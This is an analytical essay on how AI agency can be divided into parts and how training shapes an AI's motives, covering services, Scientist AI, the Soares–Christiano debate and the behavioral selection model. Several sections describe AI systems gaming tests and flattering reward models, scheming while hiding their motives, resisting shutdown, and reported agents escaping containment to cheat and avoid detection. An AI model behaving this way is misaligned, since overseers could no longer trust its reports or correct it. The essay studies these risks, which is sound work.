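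An autonomous agent can also serve someone else's goals. Suppose Ruth is at sea without a signal and has left an agent in charge of her affairs. When the wedding moves to Sunday, the agent works out what she would want, changes her flight and cancels her Monday meeting. Ruth supplies only the goals. An executor carrying out a will and a doctor treating a patient in a coma are in the same position as the agent. The scaffolding consists mostly of arrangements that give the agent reason to follow the other person's wishes. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think much of the discussion of aligned superintelligence assumes this setup.

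Finally, a unitary agent has all four parts, including the goal. It might buy up seats to Lisbon and resell them because it wants the money. Ruth would then come across it only as a seller.

A company could market most of these as an AI travel agent, but they fail in different ways. A bad advisor wastes Ruth's money only if she takes the advice, whereas a bad tool can waste it before she checks its work. The agent left in charge could misjudge her wishes for weeks.

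### Where the division blurs

Some implementation capacity is itself an agent. If Ruth's agent pays a courier to collect her visa, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas would usually count the courier as implementation capacity, even though couriers have their own knowledge and make their own plans. When an agent gets most things done by paying others to do them, it becomes unclear whether to count those others as part of the agent.

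Splitting an agent up also has drawbacks. When Ruth consults the advisor, she has to type out everything relevant, and she may leave out the strike because she doesn't realise it matters. Much of situational awareness is knowing which facts are relevant, which depends on the goal. A reader of the essay added that capable agents also plan ways to learn more, such as phoning the airline, which ties awareness to planning and the ability to act. The reader expected parts that had developed together to work better than parts taken from different sources, and saw bureaucracies as evidence of this.

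Despite these drawbacks, a divided system might be easier to inspect, and people might be able to upgrade it one piece at a time. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas raise both possibilities but don't say whether either is true. About a year later, one of them wrote that the post was "asking a lot more questions than it's answering" and that they hadn't got much further since, but still found it useful as a background model that helps people avoid confused assumptions. That seems fair, because the four parts can be used to describe a system but not to identify which systems will work best.

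### From services to roles

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name Drexler as a major inspiration. In his 2019 report, Drexler recommends that engineers begin with a useful behaviour, which he calls a service, and ask how to produce it, rather than begin with a complex system and ask how it would behave, as earlier writers had. Each service performs a limited task with limited resources. Complicated services combine simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others.

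In this model, known as Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, because developing new services is itself one of the services. If nobody had built a tool for booking Portuguese trains, other services could interpret Ruth's request, ask her to clarify it, build and test the tool, and monitor it in use.

Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Advances in AI could then speed up further advances. In the more familiar account of rapid progress, an AI rewrites itself and becomes more intelligent each time, but in this model no single system needs to modify itself. A translation program doesn't need the systems that developed it, and testers can examine a stable product thoroughly before release. Similarly, a central development system could learn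 from the millions of miles that a fleet of driverless cars covers each day, without each car having to learn for itself.

Drexler also thinks strong optimisation can restrain a service. Making a translator better and cheaper means concentrating its computation on translating, so computation spent on long-term schemes would be wasted. But he also lists many risks, including that services could empower bad actors or help people build dangerous agents. He wants more research into the conditions under which a collection of services starts to behave like an agent.

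Drexler's later open-agency model divides agency into roles. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, task-limited agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and monitors report the results so that the plan can change. Suppose a firm needs to get forty people to Lisbon. Three models each draft an itinerary, and critics look for missed connections and hidden fees. The office manager picks one itinerary, a booking program buys the tickets within a fixed budget, and another model checks the confirmations.

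Drexler himself mentions travel planning, and thinks the pattern scales up to building a factory or developing a drug. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls designs that follow this pattern "agency architectures". It compares them to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon, where no single person understands everything and no single agent controls the whole. Drexler accepts that a unitary agent may be efficient and unproblematic for playing board games or driving a car.

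This scheme divides planning capacity between one system that generates plans and another that chooses among them. It also adds a stage for assessing the results, which the four-part division lacks. However, Drexler stresses that he is describing roles rather than the systems that fill them, and that one very capable model could fill them all. The separation would then consist only of what the firm asks each copy of the model to do and allows it to see.

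His case for the safety of these designs depends mainly on giving each system a deadline and a budget, so that it has little reason to gather resources. Whether training produces systems that care only about their assignments is a separate question.

### Would a single agent outcompete the services?

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

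Ngo gave several reasons for thinking unified agents would have the advantage. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass this impression on to a service for writing essays. He accepted that advanced AI might consist of modules, but doubted that a system whose modules people could specify, or even understand, would keep up with one that learned its own internal structure. He also pointed out that if any useful computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of the human brain, and the lobes combined are dangerous in all the usual ways.

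Efficiency might also favour combining services. People use most of the same faculties for most tasks, so one system that has those faculties and learns new tasks quickly could be cheaper than many separate ones. Firms would also have a reason to remove people. A firm wouldn't need a chief executive who couldn't improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's way of carrying it out. Its owners might then merge the two AIs and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

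Even if every service stays limited, some overseer has to choose and combine services for each new task. Ngo thought it would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning, and would have to operate for very long periods, which would make it much like the agent that the services model was supposed to make unnecessary. He guessed that Drexler would reply by dividing the overseer into services as well. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete.

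Large language models have given each of them some support. In a 2023 retrospective, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, converse and write code. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that combining so many functions in one agent would be too complicated, and he thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed. This fits Ngo's point about shared faculties. But developers adapt general models to particular jobs with instructions and further training, so a general model can still have a narrow role. None of this answers the objection about the overseer, which becomes more pressing when a firm lets one model assign work to others for longer periods.

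In the same retrospective, Drexler described his framing as "additive rather than subtractive", and said it assumed that concerns about agents were important. Under the services model, dangerous superintelligent agents could even emerge fairly easily. Someone can therefore accept much of the model and still worry mainly about unitary agents. Ngo took roughly this view. He expected unified agents to overtake systems of services eventually, and thought, with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on those agents.

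### When a set of parts adds up to a dangerous agent

People who worry about power-seeking need to say which systems they have in mind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives three conditions:

1. Advanced capability. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
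2. Agentic planning. It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
3. Strategic awareness. Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use that prediction in its planning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets the second condition but not the third, because its models cover only the Go board. A language model might contain a lot of knowledge about power and still fail the third condition if it never uses that knowledge to make plans.

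Carlsmith requires much less unity than the coherent-optimiser picture. He doesn't assume that the system maximises expected utility, plans all the time, or has simple, long-term or constant objectives. A system still counts as an agentic planner if it plans only after someone gives it a task, or if it is built from many interacting systems that are not agentic planners themselves. He includes the second possibility partly in response to Drexler.

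He does exclude systems that only generate plans. A language model that completes the sentence "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" isn't choosing the plan to promote an objective, so Ruth's planning advisor doesn't qualify. But suppose an engineer connects the advisor to a program that carries out its recommendations, with a standing instruction to increase a company's profits. The advisor hasn't changed, but the combined system now makes and executes plans in pursuit of an objective. If it is capable enough and uses a good enough understanding of power, it meets all three conditions. Testing the advisor alone would miss this, so an assessment has to cover the whole system, including its tools and permissions.

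### How the schemes compare

Other writers have divided agency for other purposes. In 2020 Ngo listed six traits that would make an AI capable of seeking influence as a means to its goals. One is coherence, by which he means being unified behind a single plan rather than having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions and denies that systems can always be ranked by their overall agency. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, scores low on efficacy and high on the other four. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions to help regulators match safeguards to systems. Chai and Railton's working paper, updated in July 2026, has seven dimensions.

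| Scheme | What it lists | Separable parts or scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt and Douglas | Goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness, planning capacity | Parts that different systems can supply |
| Drexler | Proposing plans, choosing, carrying out, assessing | Roles that one system or several can fill |
| Ngo | Self-awareness, planning, judging plans by outcomes, scale of concern, coherence, flexibility | Traits that a system or a group has to some degree |
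| Carlsmith | Advanced capability, agentic planning, strategic awareness | Conditions for a whole system |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality (acting for reasons) | Scores for one system |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Scores for one system as deployed |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | Scores for one system, some of which depend on others |

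Goals and planning are the most common items, although some schemes combine them. Carlsmith includes objectives in agentic planning, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure how complicated a goal the system can handle, which is largely a measure of its planning. Several schemes also include understanding of the world or power to affect it. Autonomy appears in all three schemes that score systems and in none of the others. This makes sense because autonomy depends on how much the people around the system still do, and isn't a component that could be removed from the system.

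Schemes that use the same word don't always measure the same thing. Dung says that language models without added tools lack even minimal efficacy, because they only produce text that a human has to act on. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 of 5 for efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. They also give it partial autonomy, whereas Dung notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it and so lacks even minimal autonomy. A regulator who set a threshold for "efficacy" would have to say which definition applied.

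A system can be scored separately on several properties without having a separate component for each, just as a person's height and weight can vary independently without being separate parts of the body. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality, and a Waymo driverless car 4 and 2, but they don't suggest that either property could be removed and installed in another system. Chai and Railton's seven dimensions are more closely connected, since some are defined in terms of others. They define expectation as combining representation with goal-directedness to assign expected values to possible actions, and autonomy as exercising the other six capacities without outside control. Together, the seven form what they call a "functional kind", a set of capacities that lets a system pursue a goal across time and changing circumstances.

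Scores are still useful for describing a finished system, but they need updating whenever the scaffolding changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. They leave open how much an agent must change to count as a different one.

### Perception, memory and persistence

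Most of the schemes barely cover perception. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas include it in situational awareness, but admit that this lumps together an encyclopaedia, a camera that the agent can point, and the knowledge of which ball to watch in a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention perceiving the environment in their definition of efficacy, yet any system that only observes scores 0 on their scale. Chai and Railton's "representation", which includes detecting features of the environment, comes closest to a separate entry for perception.

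Memory is missing from all seven lists. Chai and Railton reserve episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, for more sophisticated agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat memory as an addition that lets a system handle more complex goals. But an agent can have all the parts Cotton-Barratt and Douglas list and still buy Ruth a second ticket on Tuesday because it has no record of buying one on Monday. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes designs in which engineered software outside the learned model can handle memory, action selection and the connection to sensors. In such designs, developers may find memory much easier to inspect or limit than the model's goals, since they can read or delete the memory log.

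Persistence, in the sense of a goal that lasts from one task to the next, has no entry of its own either. Ngo's coherence comes closest, because he counts people as less coherent when their goals change a lot over time. One reader of Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's essay wanted to put persistence first, drawing on active inference, a theory that treats an agent as something that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings despite disturbances. Another participant replied that connecting an oracle to a program that acts on its answers could cause serious harm even if the system had no tendency to preserve itself, for instance by distorting what people see in a recommendation feed. How long a system's goal lasts still affects what it has reason to do, as with the flight-booking agent and the ten-year investment fund.

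## Can planning ability exist without goals?

Dividing agency into parts assumes that a system can make good plans while its goals come from somewhere else. In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares argued that this separation becomes very hard to imagine once the plans are long enough. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares had shown only that such systems "want" things in a harmless sense.

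### Soares's argument

Soares began with two observations about the language models of the time. They did badly at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and they didn't behave much as though they wanted anything. He thought these were more or less the same fact. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A long task in the real world will run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
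2. No system can write out a complete plan in advance, because the plan would need an instruction for every possible surprise.
3. The system therefore has to revise its plan as it goes.
4. The revisions will reach the intended result only if they keep aiming at the same target.
5. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks will bring about the same outcome from many starting points and in spite of many obstacles.
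6. To do that is to "want" the outcome, in a purely behavioural sense.

Step 2 is stronger than it looks. Suppose a research project involves twenty experiments with three possible results each. A plan that covered every sequence of results would have about 3.5 billion branches, and some results might force the researchers to rethink the theory behind the later experiments. Running a reasoner that deals only with the results that occur takes far less work. Soares concluded that an oracle asked for a complete plan would either fail, return a plan that involves running another reasoner, or need constant updates and recommend one action at a time. In the last two cases, people have to trust a reasoner that is working in real time.

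The post on the Computational Complexity blog objects that goal-oriented behaviour comes from an AI's training and is not evidence of independent agency. Soares could accept this, since the machine still steers around obstacles even if it does so because of its training.

He also claimed, with less argument by his own admission, that the target needn't be the one the developers intended. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and later invented contraception. If an AI's targets differ from its developers' in the same way, an attempt to shut it down is another of the obstacles it is good at dealing with.

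### Christiano's reply

Christiano argues that a system that is good at saying which action would produce the most X may be just as good at saying which would produce the most Y, if someone asks. If so, its skill is in predicting the consequences of actions, and anyone who can write a prompt can control what it "wants". Arguments about AI risk, however, rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares defined wanting so that any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, then concluded without justification that the system would undermine safety measures.

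Daniel Kokotajlo defended Soares by separating whether a system wants things from whether people will be able to see and control those wants. He agreed that a system that wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things.

Ryan Greenblatt gave an example of a system that might pursue a long-term result without wanting it. An AI works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates its latest actions by how useful they seem for the project. This training might produce an AI that aims to please the rater in the next hour. The six-month goal would belong to the people and the procedure around it, much as a short-sighted employee can serve a manager's long-term plan. Another participant objected that companies work only because employees want to satisfy their bosses. Greenblatt agreed that some wanting was involved but thought it need not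 extend over months, and that how far ahead it extended mattered a lot for how dangerous the system would be.

Christiano seems to be right that the argument has a gap. Steps 1 to 6 show that something in the overall system must keep the target fixed, and a line of text in the scaffolding can do that. Soares's conclusion about shutdown also requires the target to stay fixed when the system's users try to change it.

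Redirecting a system before it starts is easier than redirecting it halfway through. Suppose an agent will move a company's files to either of two new servers, depending on its instructions. This shows that its goal comes from the prompt, so it could pass Christiano's test. But if someone tells it to stop when the job is half done, it might stop, or it might treat the message as a fault to work around.

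### The chess program

People who think planning requires goals and people who don't can both cite chess programs as evidence. Soares said that a chess program wants to win in a limited sense, because it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays. A commenter replied that the program would do nothing to stop him if he flipped the board over, swapped the pieces mid-game or refused to make its moves for it. If the program does want to win, then wanting tells us little about how a machine behaves in the real world, and if it doesn't, then excellent long-term planning is possible without wanting.

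This dilemma goes away if we specify which obstacles we mean. A chess program is extremely goal-directed in choosing moves on the board, but not at all in dealing with hands, plugs and tables, which its model of the world leaves out. Its planning is also easy to separate from its goal. If a programmer reversed the scores it gives to winning and losing positions, the same search would look for ways to lose. Drexler adds in *The Resource Frame* that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

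Planning can exist without any goal that extends beyond the task, as it does in a chess program. However, the program is harmless partly because it has no information about the world outside the game. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot, unlike a real chess program, has the information that it can be unplugged and is able to prevent it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about machines being switched off, so their safety can't depend on lacking that information.

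### The predictions of 2023

Another commenter asked Soares for predictions that could turn out false, and offered some of his own. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he was 85% confident that models about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolding that prompts a model to plan, criticise, act and review, and little from the model itself.

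AI models have done well in tests of short fiction. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* describes a test in which readers judged whether a human or an AI had written each of eight fantasy stories. They were right about three on average, and AI had written three of the four stories they liked best. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* reaches a similar conclusion about flash fiction, but attributes the result to the professionals' entries, which it describes as very bad, and notes that novels require different skills. Neither test required a plot to stay coherent for four hundred pages, so the bet about novels remains open.

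The evidence on long tasks is clearer in software, where models now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These agents return to their target after a failed test or a missing file, as Soares expected, and they mostly take that target from their instructions, as Christiano expected. The prediction about scaffolding has proved less accurate. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, lists "agentic training", in which reinforcement learning teaches the model itself to use tools and complete tasks, as a standard part of how developers now make models. Greenblatt said in 2023 that his reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came to depend on such training.

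Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents suggest that controlling the prompt is not enough to control an agent's behaviour. They don't establish that the agents had lasting goals of their own, because an agent that cares only about its current task may still break out of a container to complete it.

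It's harder to say whether such agents are still "tool-like". The commenter admitted that he couldn't define the term in a way Soares would accept, and another participant thought the lack of a definition explained almost all of the disagreement. Christiano instead predicted that models which earn high reward in many settings will tend to want reward, or something closely tied to it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence rather than with task length in particular.

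### Ulterior motives and dangerous plans

Even if planning and goals can be separated in principle, developers may fail to separate them. People choosing locks can work out how to burgle their own homes without wanting to burgle them, but a financial adviser who earns commission may recommend the wrong fund. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas compare the problem to this kind of conflict of interest. They worry that training a strong general planner might accidentally give it goals of its own, which would then distort its plans, or that a developer might insert such goals on purpose.

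They worry less about fixed biases, such as never suggesting anything illegal. A fixed bias differs from an ulterior motive in how the planner responds to obstacles. Suppose a travel planner keeps recommending the same airline, and the user rules that airline out. A planner with a simple bias recommends another. If it has an ulterior motive, it may start to exaggerate the delays at rival airlines, or suggest a date when only its favourite flies. A tester could block the suspected target in several ways and check whether the planner still steers users towards it, although a planner that recognised the test might behave well until it was over.

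Some researchers at MIRI argue that a plan powerful enough to transform the world is dangerous regardless of the motives behind it, because most ways of forcing through a very difficult result have side effects that people wouldn't survive. If someone asks a planner with no goals to end all infectious disease within a year, and then carries out a plan that nobody can understand, the planner's lack of goals doesn't protect anyone from those side effects.

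The argument applies best to plans that people carry out without understanding them. With more modest plans, the user can ask what else will happen and get a second opinion. An honest planner would mention the side effects when asked, whereas one with an ulterior motive might hide them. So removing ulterior motives makes a dangerous plan easier to catch, as long as somebody checks the plan.

### What a planner must know

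A good planner also needs to know how the world responds to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. In their setting, the world has a finite number of states. The agent picks from at least two actions, and the world moves to a new state with a fixed probability, P, that depends only on the current state and the action. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state in full and doesn't choose its actions at random.

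Someone gives this agent a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem is that anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every P, with an error of at most:

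√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5, an agent that does at least 90% as well as the best agent on goals of depth 101 must contain a model with an error of at most about 0.07. An agent that does only 10% as well usually fails, but it must contain an equally accurate model if it can manage that on much longer goals, of depth 901.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. A researcher tells a robot to press a red or blue button and then try the door a hundred times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most 60 times, or if it presses blue and the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses blue. If the researcher replaces 60 with 80, it presses red. The robot switches at about 70, so the researcher can work out how often the door opens without asking the robot for a prediction.

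Richens and colleagues also tested this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

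Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent must contain a model of its environment even if it randomises its choices or sees only part of the state, although randomising makes the recovered model less accurate. The proof also requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals than the earlier result did.

In the theorem, the researcher supplies the goal and can change it at will, so the agent is very close to the redirectable planner that Christiano described. The theorem therefore does not establish whether a capable agent has a goal of its own. The proof also does not assume the axioms of rational choice. The method could not uncover a hidden goal either, since it recovers the world model from the agent's choices and the goal the agent was given. A system that served every goal faithfully would give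 the same answers as one that did so only while waiting for a better opportunity to pursue its own.

Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is in principle enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a planner without goals, but it also means that a pure predictor needs little added to it to become a planner.

### Scientist AI

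The fullest attempt to build understanding without goals is Scientist AI, a design from a group led by Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies are trying to build. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the design by dividing agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the available means of acting). They try to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

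In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a formal safety case for the central component, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. They think current models pick up unintended goals from imitating people and from training that rewards them for the effects of their answers, and the design has a remedy for each.

The Predictor's training data is changed to avoid imitation. An ordinary model that reads thousands of pleas for survival learns to write such pleas. The Predictor's data would instead record who wrote each sentence and when, and the Predictor would have to explain why they wrote it. One possible explanation is that the sentence is true. Users could then ask whether something is true without getting an imitation of what people say about it.

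The training process doesn't score the Predictor on anything that happens after it gives an answer, so the Predictor isn't rewarded for the effects of its answers. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors panic at the forecast, and the bank fails. Scoring the forecast against that outcome would reward the Predictor for helping to cause it. Developers may add the failure to the data for a later training run, but they can't count it in favour of the Predictor that made the forecast. They also can't use such outcomes to choose between two versions of the Predictor.

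Any agency then comes from ordinary code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of scaffolding that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system doesn't install the patch if the estimated risk of a specified harm is too high.

The safety argument considers all the Predictors that training might produce. To cause a serious disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and Bengio and colleagues expect such Predictors to be very rare. Their bound is:

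P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training objective equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or C for a real system.

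Bengio and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that a system trained to predict well might act to make the world more predictable. They reply that training never rewards this. Another is that the system may contain information that its outputs leave out. They admit that they have only partly solved this problem, because some of what a network represents may have no equivalent in words.

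In the bank example, a forecast of 5% might keep depositors calm and a forecast of 90% might cause a run, so either could be accurate once published. Choosing which one to publish therefore affects what happens to the bank. The design leaves this choice to the scaffolding, under explicit rules, so that people can see how it is made.

A more serious doubt concerns C. To predict what people will do, a network has to model planning, and it may learn one general planning mechanism that it reuses for many questions. If that mechanism began to influence the Predictor's own answers, the resulting errors would be coordinated, and a thousand errors from one cause are much more likely than a thousand independent ones. Bengio and colleagues reply that the deviations would still form a rare pattern that training does not directly favour. This is plausible, but it's an empirical claim about how networks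 learn, and the theorem assumes it.

The safety case also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It lists what the data processing must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will first serve as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' agents. Scientist AI is still a detailed proposal, so it can't yet show whether a Predictor of this kind would match the best agents.

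### What people will choose to build

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would turn tools into agents even if tools worked. A system that acts for itself is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each suggestion. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. A commenter on Soares's essay thought this made the theoretical question less important, because people will add agency to any oracle they have if it helps with long tasks and is easy to add.

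This has mostly proved correct. Companies sell agents, and the first planned use of Scientist AI is to monitor them. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the organisation's current research includes agentic extensions of its own Predictor.

However, competition rewards systems for getting things done, and they can do that without keeping a goal after the job is over. Someone who uses a booking agent wants it to find another flight if the first is full, but not to keep booking flights once the trip is arranged. Gwern's argument therefore supports the forecast that people will combine planning with the ability to act, but gives much less support to the forecast that the resulting system will have lasting goals of its own. Such goals would more likely be a side effect of training than something customers asked for.

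Drexler argues that he need only show that some designs are safe. That is enough in a dispute about what is possible, where the chess program and the agent in the theorem are counterexamples to the claim that planning always brings goals of its own. But if a single badly built agent could do enormous damage, the existence of safe designs isn't enough to prevent a disaster. Either nearly everyone would have to use them, or the safe systems would have to be able to stop the others. The hope in *The Resource Frame* is for the second outcome, with capable but steerable AI helping to manage the rest, and this depends on the steerable systems keeping up with their competitors.

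## Does training produce one goal or a mixture of motives?

Any lasting goals an AI has of its own will probably come from its training. Training might strengthen a single aim that governs everything the model does, as the coherent-optimiser picture assumes, or many separate habits, each tied to the kind of task where it earned reward.

### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare these possibilities. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that affect what the AI does. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. For example, a cleaning robot's network might contain a circuit that makes the robot reach for nearby litter. If picking up litter earns reward, reinforcement learning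 strengthens that circuit. The circuit's influence is how much disabling it would change the robot's actions across many situations.

Some patterns are motivations, which favour actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result, such as long-term power or just a closing bracket after every opening bracket. This definition can fit any behaviour, because someone can always invent a motivation for each action, much as Shah could invent a utility function for a twitching robot. The model's predictions come from comparing how well different motivations would do in training.

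Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the answer. They draw a graph of what the agent's actions can cause, which in simplified form looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → other long-term results

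The arrow from reward to influence represents the training algorithm, which strengthens the patterns that contributed to high-scoring attempts. A forecaster judges a motivation by finding its target on the graph and asking whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence in deployment.

Suppose a coding task has ten tests worth one point each, one of them faulty, and a reward model adds up to five points, including one for flattery. An agent that only wants working code passes nine tests and gets four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent that also satisfies the faulty test and adds flattery gets 15. Training favours the second agent's motivations, although the developers wanted the first agent.

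Training strengthens some motivations only if the agent can't satisfy them without earning reward. Suppose the system also copies each reward into a log file, and the agent wants the number in the log to be high. If the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, training will strengthen this motivation. If it can edit the file, it may do that instead, and the edit won't affect training.

### Three ways to earn fifteen points

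An agent could get the full 15 points because it wants reward, or because it wants the influence in deployment that reward leads to. Mallen and Shlegeris call both kinds of agents fitness-seekers.

It could also be a schemer, which wants something further along the graph, such as a world with as many paperclips as possible in fifty years. It needs power for that, and it will get very little unless the developers deploy it, so for now it earns all the reward it can.

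Or the model could have no overall aim. One motive might lead it to satisfy faulty tests, another to flatter reward models, and a third to write tidy code. In the right balance, these motives also produce the 15-point answer. Mallen and Shlegeris call this mixture a kludge. Some of its motives may operate only in certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model made by Anthropic researchers that is motivated to cheat in coding tasks but behaves well in ordinary chat.

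All three earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favour any of them, and developers can't tell them apart by their scores. They could behave very differently after deployment. Suppose the agent now maintains a company's servers and nobody grades its work. A reward-seeker may well act as if it were still in training, in case it is. A schemer will look for ways to gain power. The kludge's behaviour depends on its particular motives, and it may keep doing what it did in training.

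Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an experiment that could reveal some of these motives. Developers put the agent in an isolated container and honestly offer it control over its own training there. A pure reward-seeker that believes the offer sets its reward to the maximum, even though this reveals its motive. An agent that wants influence in deployment holds back because the developers might decide not to deploy it, and a schemer has the same reason to hold back.

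The danger a reward-seeker poses depends on how far ahead it looks. In reinforcement learning, an episode is a set of actions that share a reward. An agent that cares only about its current episode has little to gain from seeking power if the episode is one short coding task. If it treats a whole deployment as a single episode, it might have time to take control and use it to raise its score. Redwood Research also describes agents that care only about the reward from a single action, which would find it even harder to carry out a long plan.

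### What else affects the outcome

Several considerations besides reward could favour either a general aim or a set of separate habits. A general aim helps with unfamiliar tasks. If an agent has no suitable habit for a new environment but can work out what will score well there, training strengthens its tendency to work that out. But if developers use only a few kinds of grader, one habit for each might be enough.

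Acting from habit is also quicker than reasoning. A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal and be ready to stop earning reward when a better opportunity comes along. If no such opportunity arises in training, that readiness goes unused and may disappear, leaving an ordinary reward-seeker. However, there are far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than ways to seek reward, so schemers would be common if training picked more or less at random from the motivations that score well.

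How a model turns out also depends on its properties before reinforcement learning. Current models often finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them. Their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates one reason the starting point matters, a "rich-get-richer" effect. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat fitness as one factor in a forecast, like evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which has to be combined with a prior.

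Developers also select among motives when they test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results. This selects against an obvious reward-seeker, but it could favour a schemer that hides its motives well. Ideally it favours the motives the developers intended. Those motives may also survive if a few unintended ones earn the reward they miss.

Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their model will be of little help if early events have lasting effects. For instance, a few penalties for a crude form of cheating might stop an agent from ever trying a subtler form that training would have rewarded. The model also leaves out reflection. A person who values both honesty and popularity may think about which matters more, and an AI might do the same with its motives. Mallen later agreed that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motivations. This omission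 is serious when choosing between the two pictures, because Grace's argument for coherence relies partly on agents revising their own preferences. Training could produce a mixture of motives that the AI later turns into something more like a single goal.

### Usefulness, survival and imitation

Drexler also argues from selection that AI won't have a survival drive by default. Developers select AI systems for usefulness, and *The Resource Frame* compares this to the breeding of domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and companionship, and cattle for docility and milk, and many of the resulting traits would be a handicap in the wild.

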